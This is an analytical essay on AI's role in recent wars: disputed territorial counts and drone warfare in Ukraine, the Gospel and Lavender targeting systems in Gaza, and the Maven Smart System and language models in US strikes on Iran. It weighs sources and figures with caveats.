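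The two counts for 10 to 17 February 2026 fit that explanation. ISW had Russia losing 19 square miles (49 square kilometres), while DeepState's data had it gaining 6.6 (17 square kilometres), according to Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Feb. 18, 2026* (2026). DeepState's updates that week mentioned Ukrainian troops clearing out infiltrators but no liberated settlements, which suggests that it had never marked that ground as Russian.

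ISW's analysts also recorded some Russian losses by reclassifying areas from Russian advance to infiltration zone, according to Ukrinform's *ISW* (2026), so a Russian loss on their map does not mean that Ukraine liberated the same area. AFP calculated from ISW's data that scattered Russian troops remained in about three-quarters of the ground Ukraine had regained, according to The Moscow Times (2026). If that share applies to April's 116 square kilometres, about 29 had no Russian soldiers in them.

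ISW's headline figure is better for judging how much ground Russia can hold and build on, while a count that includes infiltration is better for judging how much ground Ukraine can still use safely.

### From 13 square kilometres a day to almost none

The counts agree much better on the trend. DeepState found that Russia took 12% less ground in April than in March, although it launched 2.2% more assaults (UNITED24 Media, *Russian territorial gains diminish in April despite increased assault activity*, 2026). ISW's average daily rates also show a slower advance.

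| Period | Russian net advance, square kilometres a day |
|---|---|
| January to April 2025 | 9.76 |
| August 2025 | 16.65 |
| 2025 as a whole | 13.2 |
| January to April 2026 | 2.9 |
| June 2026 | 1.03 |
| October 2026 | −0.88 |
| November 2026 | less than 0.7 |

Russia made more use of infiltration over the course of 2025, so a series that excludes infiltrated ground exaggerates the slowdown. ISW warns that this makes comparisons between the years difficult, according to Kyiv Post (2026). Even with infiltrated ground included, Russia advanced about 4.6 square kilometres a day from January to 21 May 2026, less than half its rate a year earlier.

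ISW estimated that Russia lost a net 27 square kilometres in October 2026, or 76 with infiltration included (Critical Threats, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026*, 2026). President Zelensky claimed a smaller net gain for Ukraine, saying its forces liberated 96.2 square kilometres, 10.4 more than Russia took (Ukrinform, *У жовтні Сили оборони звільнили більше території, ніж захопили росіяни*, 2026).

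ISW estimated that Russia gained just under 20 square kilometres in November. Black Bird Group estimated that Russia lost 88 that month and 257 over three months, according to Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*. A retired officer from Russian-held Luhansk told the Russian news agency TASS that Russia had taken about 300 in November, Lenta.ru reported in *Стала известна площадь взятых армией России под контроль территорий в ноябре* (2026). ISW's count was more favourable to Ukraine than Black Bird Group's in April but less favourable in November, so no fixed correction for bias would bring the counts into line.

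Russian officials' claims differ much more from the other figures. In April the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, claimed Russia had taken over 1,700 square kilometres since early 2026, but ISW could confirm only 381.5 (ISW, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 21, 2026*, 2026). By December Russia was claiming 6,500 for the year. Ukraine's army chief put the figure at about 1,700 (Vivdych, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*, 2026). He had no reason to exaggerate Russia's gains, so his figure is probably not too high. It works out at 5 square kilometres a day, a bit more than a third of the 2025 pace.

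Casualties per square kilometre, a popular measure of who is winning, becomes misleading when net gains approach zero. Re: Russia estimates roughly 100 casualties per square kilometre for the 2024 and 2025 offensives. Dividing November's 68,104 casualties by a net gain of under 20 square kilometres gives more than 3,400, and the ratio is meaningless for October, when Russia lost ground. Smart and Pfarrer report that Russian troops seized or consolidated nearly 197 square kilometres in November, before subtracting losses elsewhere. That gives about 350 casualties per square kilometre, more than three times the 2025 figure.

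### Interception rates and the price of an interceptor

Russia sent 1,567 attack drones at Ukraine on 13 and 14 May, and the Ukrainian Air Force reported stopping 1,473 of them, or 94%. The 1,473 include drones it "suppressed", usually by jamming. A jammed drone that comes down in a field counts the same as one that a missile destroys over a power station. If Russia mixed cheap decoys into the raid, as it often does, the rate is also a poor measure of how many dangerous drones got through.

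By early December Ukraine was reporting that it stopped 83% of drones overall and just over three-quarters of the fast, jet-powered ones. If the May and December rates are both right, the share getting through has almost tripled, from 6% to 17%. The May figure comes from a single raid, so the real change may be smaller. But in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, Jomini of the West (2026) also found that a larger share of drones got through in the last week of November, and that more of them were jet-powered. Of the 1,960 drones that Zelensky said Russia launched in one recent week, 17% would be about 330.

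Small interceptor drones, which chase other drones and ram them or explode beside them, stopped around 30% of Russia's attack drones in the May raid. Near the front, they mostly target reconnaissance and strike drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, claimed they downed over 33,000 drones in March, twice as many as in February, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones shift war's course, even Russia admits edge* (2026).

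The Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor, costs about $2,300. A basic Shahed-type drone, the long-range model Russia copied from Iran, costs at least $35,000. Air defence missiles usually cost far more than their targets, but Ukraine could use 15 Stings against each Shahed and still spend less than Russia did on the drone. If it needs five, each kill costs $11,500, about a third of the price of the Shahed.

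The price ratio between interceptors and Shaheds leaves out the radars, crews and network that direct the interceptors. It also leaves out the damage from drones that get through, which can cost far more than a Shahed. The ratio is therefore a better guide to how long Ukraine can keep defending itself than to how well protected its cities are. The Kyiv Independent argues that Ukraine can also build more interceptors like the Sting than Russia can build Shaheds, because the interceptors use commercial parts and 3D-printed bodies. Neither the price advantage nor the production advantage seems to depend much on AI.

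### Strikes behind the front

The biggest change in 2026 was in what Ukraine calls middle strikes, attacks on supplies, headquarters and air defences roughly 20 to 200 kilometres behind the front. ISW matched footage to a location for 41 such strikes in January, 61 in February and 115 in March. These figures are minimums, because ISW could count only strikes with published footage. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, claimed over 350, apparently for March alone.

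Zelensky said in early May that such strikes had doubled since March and quadrupled since February. That implies they doubled from February to March, and ISW's independent count rose 1.9 times. So the growth rate is quite well supported even though the total is not.

Syrskyi's larger claims are harder to use. He said that Ukrainian drones flew more than 11,000 sorties a day and struck over 150,000 verified targets in March, or about 44 targets per 100 sorties. That ratio isn't directly comparable with the 10 to 20% success rate that CSIS reported for strikes without autonomous navigation, because one bomber drone can hit several targets in a sortie and crews also count shelters and equipment. He also said that the drones struck 50% more targets than in February. AI guidance can't have spread through the fleet that fast, so more sorties and better flying weather are likelier explanations.

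ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) describes how Ukraine concentrated on Russian radars and air defence missiles from late 2025, which left gaps for more and larger drones. In spring those drones attacked trains and then trucks, and by May they were hitting vehicles more than 160 kilometres from the front. On 21 May the Russian-appointed governor of Kherson region restricted civilian trucks on the main road to Crimea. His decree is stronger evidence than a Ukrainian strike count, because Russian officials would not want to advertise the problem.

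Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had moved its depots from 60–80 kilometres behind the front to 100 or 120. Ignoring loading time, a truck that drives 120 kilometres instead of 70 can deliver about 40% less because it makes fewer trips. Russian units would therefore get fewer shells and less fuel even if no depots or trucks were hit.

### How far the shift went

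At the start of 2026, Re: Russia wrote that Russia had neutralised Ukraine's earlier drone advantage during 2025, and most of the forecasts it collected were for the war to continue along the same lines. By May, ISW judged that Ukraine had regained an overall drone advantage and was "out-innovating" Russia. In March, Ukrainian armoured vehicles had advanced 19 kilometres behind known Russian positions, in a zone where ISW considered such movement impossible a year before. Russia probably had to move elite units south from its main offensive to respond to the Ukrainian counterattacks.

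These effects have lasted, and they extend beyond better hits to the operational level. Russia's advance has been slow for about a year and has at times reversed, which is evidence against the view that technical leads in this war bring only small, brief gains.

But the lead has worked much better for stopping an army than for driving it out. The 257 square kilometres that Black Bird Group recorded over three months is about 0.04% of Ukraine. At that pace Ukraine would need more than a century to recover the fifth or so of the country that Russia occupies. In May ISW thought that neither side could yet carry out operational-scale manoeuvres, and it expected Russia to find countermeasures. Jomini of the West judged in December that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had very likely run out of strength, but that Ukraine's ground operations had probably paused. In the last week of November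 it recorded a sixth straight net loss for Russia but no Ukrainian gains, presumably because the ground went from Russian-held to contested.

### How much of it is AI?

ISW says there was no single cause. The order of events rules out some simple explanations.

| What changed | When | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine starts hunting the crews of Rubikon, Russia's best drone unit | August 2025 at the latest | Unclear, probably small |
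| All Ukrainian units have to use Delta | August 2025 | Some; AI tools supply part of its data |
| Russia's advance begins to slow | November 2025 | |
| Ukraine steps up strikes on air defences | Late 2025 | Guidance on some drones |
| Russian losses start to exceed recruitment | December 2025 | None directly |
| SpaceX cuts off Russian forces' Starlink satellite links | 1 February 2026 | None |
| Ukraine regains more ground than it loses for two weeks | Late February 2026 | |
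| Russian officials first report the Hornet, a drone with AI targeting | March 2026 | Large |
| Ukraine begins systematic strikes on highways far behind the front | May 2026 | Probably large |

The Hornet, an American-made fixed-wing drone, is the clearest case of AI use in the 2026 campaign. It costs about $5,000, against $68,000 for a Russian drone with a similar range and warhead. Russian military bloggers blamed it for most of the losses on their supply roads and complained that jamming didn't work on it. But it arrived about four months after the Russian advance started to slow, so it can't have started the slowdown. It may explain why the advance, unlike the year before, didn't recover when the ground dried in May.

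Even with the Hornet, the effect of AI is hard to separate from that of other advantages. The bloggers credited both its AI and its Starlink connection, which is almost impossible to jam. With that link, a pilot has less need for software that can finish an attack alone. A drone that costs a thirteenth as much as its Russian equivalent could also hit less often and still do more damage for the money.

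The number of drones could explain a good deal. Pavlo Palisa, a Ukrainian presidential aide, said in April that Ukraine had 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one. That is a modest lead across the whole front, but Ukraine could concentrate its drones. A Russian blogger claimed that it had flown 300 to 400 at once over one small area during the February counterattack. Ukraine's output has also risen steeply. Molloy gives 4.5 million FPV drones for 2025, and Zelensky now claims 10 million drones of all types a year. The categories differ, but growth on that scale could roughly double hits without any improvement in guidance.

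Russia's loss of Starlink mattered, though analysts disagree about how much. Rob Lee, an American specialist on the Russian military, called it game-changing, but ISW considers it a catalyst, because Ukraine had planned the counterattack for months and launched it by 29 January, before the cut-off. The loss also forced Russian drone crews to use antennas that were easier to spot, which helped Ukraine kill them.

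Recruitment problems explain less of Russia's slower advance in the spring than they seem to. Fedorov reported 35,203 Russian casualties in April, about the monthly average for 2025. By DeepState's count, Russia took about a third as much ground that month as in an average month of 2025. If both figures are right, Russia was losing soldiers at about the same rate as in 2025 but taking much less ground. Shortages of men probably mattered more by November, when attacks declined. Putiata also points to the loss of good pilots, since Russia's campaign to recruit students as drone operators reached only 16% of its target over four months.

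Changes in tactics best fit the timing of the slowdown in Russia's advance. Ukraine started killing Russian drone crews about three months before the advance slowed. Meanwhile, Russia expanded Rubikon so fast that its standards fell, and took drone teams away from brigades that needed them. Ukraine's new corps headquarters were also planning better, and Delta gave them a shared picture of the battlefield. Of these factors, Delta is the one where AI might matter without anyone noticing, because the benefits of software that sorts video and intercepted conversations would look like good planning.

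AI probably did little to start the slowdown and more to sustain it, mainly through middle strikes. A more precise estimate would require knowing how many drones carried guidance, and that figure is missing. Axe dates the large-scale use of guidance on FPV drones to 2025, the year the Russian advance sped up. ISW attributed the faster advance to a new Russian way of operating and technical adaptations (Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 31, 2025* (2025)). Guidance may also have helped Ukraine that year, but any benefit was smaller than Russia's gains.

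### No comparison group

None of the studies and counts in this section compares units or sectors that had an AI tool with similar ones that didn't. In the most systematic of them, Molloy interviewed 38 Ukrainians and Australians, including soldiers and drone makers, and sorted their answers into themes. Such interviews are a good way to learn how drone warfare changed, but they can't show how the war would have gone without a given tool.

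Marcel Plichta, a researcher at the University of St Andrews, compiled reports of Ukraine's long-range drone strikes from mid-2022 to early 2025. He argues in The African Mirror's *Ukraine’s drone air war has given Zelensky additional bargaining power with Putin* that the strikes did more damage than earlier analysis had predicted, partly because Russia is too big to defend everywhere. He cites NATO officials' claim that strikes in early 2024 temporarily halted about 15% of Russia's refining capacity. His data are useful for measuring damage, but he describes no comparison group and studies cheap long-range drones rather than AI.

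A better study could compare changes in hit rates, casualties and ground lost between the brigades that got guided drones early and those that got them late, since Ukraine didn't equip all its brigades at once. Ukraine's points system would complicate this, because units that hit more targets earn more equipment. The brigades with the best drones were therefore often the best brigades already, and a simple comparison would overstate the software's effect. Researchers would need records of each brigade's results before the drones arrived. The verified strike videos should make such records possible, but the Ukrainian army is unlikely to release the records during the war.

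## AI-generated targets in Gaza

In the Gaza war, Israel had nearly all the AI, aircraft and satellites, whereas in Ukraine both sides have drones, jammers and engineers who copy each other's ideas. The Gaza war is therefore a test of whether a large technical lead is enough to win. It began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas and allied groups killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 240 hostages. Israel's declared aims were to destroy Hamas and free the hostages.

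People arguing about AI in this war often fail to separate whether the software produced more targets, whether those targets were accurate, and whether hitting them brought Israel closer to its aims. These questions need separate answers because an army can generate many inaccurate targets, and hitting accurate ones may do little to advance its aims.

### What Gospel and Lavender do

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other objects as possible targets. According to a statement by Israel's military (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026, an analyst should examine each suggestion and the sources behind it, and an authorised intelligence officer should approve or reject the target. An operational commander should then decide whether to strike, after weighing legal considerations and an estimate of how many civilians that strike would harm.

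The fullest account of Lavender, a system that rates how likely people are to be fighters, comes from Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Engineers trained the system on data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software then searched for the same characteristics among Gaza's other residents and gave each person a score from 1 to 100.

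People's scores depend heavily on which characteristics the system uses. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests characteristics that such a system could use, including changing phones every few months and moving often. By late November 2023 the war had displaced 1.7 million people in Gaza, so a model that relied on frequent moves would have raised the scores of displaced civilians. Fortune (2024) relays a claim that the training data included civil defence workers. If so, the model probably gave rescue workers scores that were too high.

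The IDF denies most of this. It calls Lavender a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says nobody becomes a target just for being in it. The Conversation contrasts this denial with Israel's claim to have fought the first "AI war" in 2021. The IDF mostly describes its rules, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Lavender could also be a database and still hold scores that a model produced.

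Other tools handle later steps. According to Abraham, Where's Daddy tracked people on the list and alerted the army when they entered their family homes, where they were easier to find than in the field. Fire Factory speeds up the planning of air strikes. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, dates it to the 2021 Gaza operation.

### The published figures and their sources

| Figure | Source | Israeli military's position | Can outsiders check it? |
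|---|---|---|---|
| 50 targets a year without AI, 100 a day with it | Aviv Kochavi, former chief of staff, on the 2021 operation | Its former chief's figure | No |
| 15,000 targets struck in the first 35 days | IDF spokesperson | Its own figure | Only roughly, from pictures of the damage |
| Up to 37,000 people flagged by Lavender | Abraham's officers | Lavender is not a list of approved targets | No |
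| Errors in about 10% of cases | Abraham's officers | No published error rate; says it verifies the data | No |
| About 20 seconds of review per person | One of those officers | Its rules require an analyst's full review | No |
| 78% of Gaza's buildings damaged or destroyed by July 2025 | UN satellite analysis | | Yes |
| More than 72,000 people killed by February 2026 | Gaza's Health Ministry | Officials reportedly accepted about 70,000 in January 2026 | Largely, from lists of names |

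Outsiders can count destroyed buildings and deaths, but they can't trace a strike to a specific AI recommendation. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* also reports that nobody has been able to document when and where the army used these tools.

The officers' figures therefore depend on anonymous testimony, and there is less of it than the number of reports suggests. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had worked with the systems during the war. +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian, whose report drew on the same people. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, September 2026) introduced a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Some of the soldiers had already appeared in Abraham's earlier articles, so the documentary adds witnesses but is only partly independent of those articles.

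The New York Times supported part of this account in December 2024, when it reported from its own interviews that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. Abraham's sources had given a similar limit, 15 or 20, for strikes on junior members of Hamas. No comparable second source has emerged for the 10% error rate or the 20 seconds.

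### More targets, and where they came from

Israel struck about 430 targets a day in the first 35 days of the war. In its four previous large operations in Gaza, between 2008 and 2021, it struck 100 to 190 a day, according to totals in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, +972 Magazine's 2023 investigation of Gospel. The supply of targets clearly grew. But Kochavi's popular comparison of 50 targets a year with 100 a day exaggerates the software's share of that growth, because the first figure comes from the slowest periods of the past and the second from the busiest days of a war. In 2014, Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in 51 days, which would have taken a century to find at 50 a year.

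Even at 100 a day, Gospel would have produced only 3,500 targets in 35 days, less than a quarter of the total. The army had a stock of targets when the war began, but not a large one. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, recounts a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. If he was right, the army had to approve at least 10,000 more over the next 33 days, or about 300 a day.

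Gospel alone can't explain that increase, because Israel already had it in 2021. Intelligence sources told +972 that after ten days of that year's operation, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force had no targets of military value left. By October 2023 the army had become willing to hit much more. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said he used to get approval for a strike on a house that was expected to kill five civilians only if a senior commander lived there. Now, as he understood it, the army could mark the home of any Hamas fighter as a target.

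Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members. If the rules allow strikes only on the homes of, say, 300 commanders, software can find at most 300 homes to strike, however fast it runs. Looser rules also help little if the army doesn't know where the other 29,700 members live, so the software and the new rules probably made each other more effective.

Many of the early targets needed little AI. In the first five days, about half of the targets were what the army calls power targets, mostly high-rises and public buildings. One source said staff looked for towers where they could attribute half a floor to Hamas.

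The pace of strikes then fell. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. This probably works out to fewer than 300 a day after 10 November, excluding a week's truce. Lavender's list alone had more than 22,000 names, so by then the pace probably depended more on aircraft, bombs or commanders' decisions than on the supply of targets.

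### How accurate the targets were

Lavender's 10% error rate must mean that about one flagged person in ten was not a fighter, or about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list at its peak. If Lavender had instead wrongly flagged 10% of all the civilians it scored, scoring a million adults would have put about 97,000 civilians on the list.

Intelligence staff got the figure by checking a random sample of several hundred names by hand against the army's own information on who belonged to Hamas. The check therefore measured how well the software agreed with Israeli intelligence, and would have missed any errors in that intelligence.

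The error rate also depends on the score at which a person counts as a suspect. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, citing the Guardian, reports one officer's account that the total kept changing with where the army set that threshold. Commanders were demanding more targets, and lowering the threshold was an easy way to supply them. The evidence against the people this added would have been weaker, so the error rate among them was probably above 10%.

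RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no sign that the army corrected the model while using it. The IDF says it regularly updates the database, but correcting the model is harder because the army would need to find out which of the people it killed were not fighters.

Careful human review could have caught many errors. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name said he mostly checked that the person was male. This may be the automation bias that experimenters measure, but the army didn't need such short checks to keep its pace. At an hour per name, 200 officers working eight-hour shifts could have reviewed all 37,000 in about 23 days. Kochavi said the army's targeting division had hundreds of staff. Even with their other work, they could have spent far more than 20 seconds on each name, though an hour may be too little to establish who someone is.

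Even when the name was correct, a strike could fail because the person wasn't there. Abraham and Szor write that the target was often absent. Amnesty International investigated a strike on 10 October 2023 that killed 40 people in Gaza City and found that a Hamas member lived in the building but was out at the time. For example, if 90% of names were correct and the person was home for 80% of strikes, only 72% of strikes would have reached a fighter, before counting bombs that missed or people who survived.

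Targets in tunnels were even harder to locate. According to *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, another +972 investigation, republished by AURDIP, the army often knew a commander's position only to within tens or hundreds of metres, and bombed the whole area. Better data sorting can't make the location more precise if no sensor can detect what is underground.

### Precision and the number of strikes

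Israel's case for these tools starts with the volume of data. Hamas had tens of thousands of fighters who hid among civilians, and no staff could have read all the intercepts and images by hand. An analyst who sees every relevant source at once should make fewer mistakes than one who sees half of them. According to The Jerusalem Post, the IDF told the Washington Post that the tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage", but the IDF has published no figures that would let anyone test this.

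Human Rights Watch (2024), by contrast, found that four Israeli tools, including Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Mobile phone data, for example, can be unreliable because families share phones and people swap them during a war.

Critics of the tools also argue that greater accuracy does not guarantee restraint. Ben Daniel writes that as Israeli bombs grew more accurate, the number of unintended victims rose, because precision became an argument for using more force. If better intelligence halves civilian deaths per strike but the army carries out four times as many strikes, total civilian deaths double. The IDF's claims about individual strikes and the critics' claims about the war as a whole could therefore both be true.

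Ben Daniel's own evidence suggests that Israel could have killed on this scale without AI, although he argues that it could not. In the exchange with Halevi, Netanyahu said that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down, which an air force can do without software. Israel had also begun bombing family homes systematically by 2014, before it had Gospel. The Associated Press found that about 89% of the people killed in those strikes were unarmed residents. With AI, Israel seems to have extended this practice to many more homes.

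Generating targets with AI may also have made strikes easier to approve. Staff sorted targets by the number of civilians a strike would probably kill, and a general directive could approve every target below a set number. The IDF says its procedures forbid approving strikes by category. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) argues that engineers, analysts and commanders share the decision so widely that nobody is fully responsible for it. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data, but the IDF also describes the work as divided among an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander.

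That division is also the basis of the best objection to NAZA. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA's allegation of a system*, points out that intelligence and casualty estimates went into decisions that other people made, so the film's witnesses saw only part of the process. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, also doubts how much the witnesses knew first-hand. This is a good reason to distrust an intelligence officer's account of why a commander approved a strike, but a weaker reason to doubt what officers say about their own work, such as how long they spent on each name or what casualty estimate they wrote in the file. The commanders' records could settle much of this, but they are secret.

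Lawyers dispute whether Lavender was lawful even if it worked as designed. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak conclude that it violates international humanitarian law.

### Hamas's losses and Israel's aims

Late in November 2023 the Israeli army estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 armed militants. By then it had struck more than 15,000 targets, so by its own estimate it had killed at most one militant for every five targets. Many of those targets were tunnels, launchers or empty buildings, but the ratio is low for a campaign that was trying to kill as many Hamas members as possible. Senior figures went underground when the bombing began, and according to +972's sources, Gospel mainly helped the army target junior members at home.

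Later estimates of Hamas's losses vary widely. In January 2025 Israel said it had killed about 20,000 militants. That August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli military intelligence database listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May, when Gaza's Health Ministry had counted some 53,000 deaths. By those figures, about one in six of the dead was a fighter listed in the database. The IDF said the figures were incorrect. The true number of dead fighters is probably higher than 8,900, since the army could not name everyone it killed.

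Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, said in January 2025 that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. The new recruits had less training than the fighters they replaced, so Hamas may have been much weaker at a similar size. But killing junior members shrinks a group only if it outpaces recruitment, and fifteen months of very fast targeting had barely done so.

Israel killed most of Hamas's top leaders. Soldiers on patrol came across Yahya Sinwar, who led Hamas in Gaza, by chance in October 2024. The army rescued eight living hostages, and negotiated deals freed almost all the others who came home alive. Israel can fairly argue that military pressure produced those deals. When the ceasefire of October 2025 took hold, Hamas was still organised enough to hand over the last living hostages and put armed men back on the streets.

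Killing civilians also harmed Israel. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues more generally that even a lawful strike can split a coalition or lose local people's cooperation. British targeting doctrine therefore has a policy adviser ask whether a strike is wise after the legal adviser has asked whether it is permitted, and faster software leaves the policy adviser less time to consider this.

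The war has damaged Israel's standing abroad, but it is hard to tell how much AI-generated targets contributed. A UN commission accused Israel of genocide, and in September 2025 Britain, France, Canada and Australia recognised a Palestinian state. These were responses to the deaths, hunger and destruction as a whole, however the targets were chosen.

Israel's data systems did lead directly to one setback, the loss of some Microsoft services. Israeli military data on Microsoft's servers more than doubled between March and July 2024, to 13.6 petabytes, according to Associated Press reporting that CSIS cites. In September 2025, after the Guardian and its partners revealed that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on those servers, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli defence ministry unit. But the United States kept supplying weapons throughout, so none of these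 setbacks stopped the campaign.

### One side with the AI

Israel already had a large technical lead before the war, including a border fence full of sensors and automated defences, but on 7 October Hamas knew how to disable them. Once the bombing started, Hamas's main countermeasure was to stay in tunnels, which required no software. Israel's lead gave it a huge tactical and operational advantage, but after two years the army had still not achieved its aim of destroying Hamas. As in Iran, faster strikes did not bring proportionate progress towards the political goal.

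Destroying a movement that lives among two million people and recruits from them may be impossible for any air campaign, with or without AI. An army with a more limited aim, such as stopping rocket fire for a year, might have found the same tools more useful. The war is therefore good evidence that AI superiority is not enough for victory, but weaker evidence about what the tools could do for more limited aims.

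Israel's use of Gospel in Gaza provides very little evidence about how AI targeting would work in a war between equals. Hamas had no air force, almost no air defence and no means of jamming Israeli sensors or attacking the servers that ran the software. Israel could photograph any street, listen to the phone network and take as long as it wanted between strikes. An opponent such as Russia or China would shoot down the drones that supply the pictures, feed false data into the system and hit the headquarters where officers review the targets. Gospel's output in Gaza is better treated as an upper limit on what a similar system would achieve against such an enemy.

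## Intelligence fusion and the strikes on Iran

Iran was a harder opponent than Hamas because it had air defences, ballistic missiles, long-range drones and a coastline on one of the world's main oil routes. The United States and Israel together were still far stronger. The war that began on 28 February 2026 was the first big campaign for the Maven Smart System, the main American platform for intelligence fusion.

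### From sensor feeds to a proposed strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project until its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir soon took its place. The project led to a platform called the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces a strike through the platform, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

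In 2024 CENTCOM's version of the platform drew on 179 data sources, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, and the number has grown since. The sources can include drone video, satellite radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around each possible target for an analyst to check, on a map that also shows friendly forces and civilian populations. If an officer wants to strike, the platform uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or launchers that could carry it out. The officer picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

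Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, illustrates the fusion with an invented example. Someone in Iran mentions on Telegram that a missile launcher has just passed their house. Maven matches the message with satellite data on radio emissions nearby, proposes a target, recommends a weapon and later helps assess the damage.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If Maven removed the gathering entirely, each analyst could study 33 times as many cases, or spend 33 times as long on each. Commanders decide which, and in Iran they seem to have chosen more cases.

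Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the same work used to pass through eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Replacing those systems with one is more an achievement of software design than of AI, and public claims about Maven's speed rarely separate the two.

### What language models added

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, to classified military networks. Maven's image models each do one job, while Claude lets officers ask questions about the data in ordinary language. It can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections, and read and summarise documents. Another Maven tool uses a language model for the slow paperwork of deciding what intelligence may be shared with allies.

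Accounts differ on whether Claude proposed targets in Iran. The Decoder, a technology news site, relays a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also cites a Guardian report that Palantir's system recommends weapons based on stockpiles and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. American officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

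Both accounts can be right if "the system" means Maven as a whole, to which image models, databases and Claude all contribute. Whether a point of interest counts as a target also depends partly on whether an officer has approved it.

The only published estimate of how much language models speed up Maven comes from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles American satellite imagery. The official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together, that would be a fiftyfold gain, but the official did not explain how anyone had measured it.

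The Pentagon nearly lost this part of Maven as the war began. Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its tools within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting another model to classified systems takes a lot of work. Other companies have since agreed to supply their models.

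Maven's commercial language model is also the part that rivals can match most easily. Asia Times reports that Russia introduced its own fusion platform, Svod, in early 2026, with text analysis built on adapted French and American models. Russia can download such models but has no similar way to get the 179 American data feeds that Maven uses.

### What Ukraine received, and what it built

American forces have used Maven to support Ukraine since at least 2022, and Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue called the war Project Maven's "laboratory". According to Vision of Humanity, the version the United States gave Ukraine gave commanders a clearer picture of the battlefield but left out sensitive information and the most advanced functions, so it did not provide precise targeting data.

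Nobody has published what Ukrainian commanders did better with Maven than without it, so outsiders can learn little from the trial about how much it helped. The trial does show that the United States could decide what Ukraine saw, and that it withheld the part that would have been most useful for striking targets.

Ukraine's own platform, Delta, turns reports from the front line into a map, which many of the people who supply the reports also use. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI goes through more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month and puts the targets it finds on a map, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

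Delta relies mostly on what Ukrainian drones and soldiers can see, so its coverage declines with distance from the front. Maven can cover all of Iran because it draws on satellites and intelligence agencies. But Ukrainian drone crews often control both the sensor and the weapon, so a force with less complete intelligence could still have a shorter kill chain.

### Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days. Apart from general statements by Israeli officials, there is very little evidence about what AI did. Asia Times lists the campaign among those AI supported but doesn't describe how. Some targets were already well known, such as Evin prison in Tehran. Iranian authorities said Israel's strike on the prison killed more than 70 people, and Farge (2026) reported for Reuters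 that the head of a UN investigation called it a war crime. Whatever AI contributed in June, Israel and the United States were at war with Iran again eight months later.

### The first 38 days

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving Air Force officer, treats the war's two best-known figures, more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, as evidence of what AI can do for a campaign. The 38-day total averages about 340 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's count.

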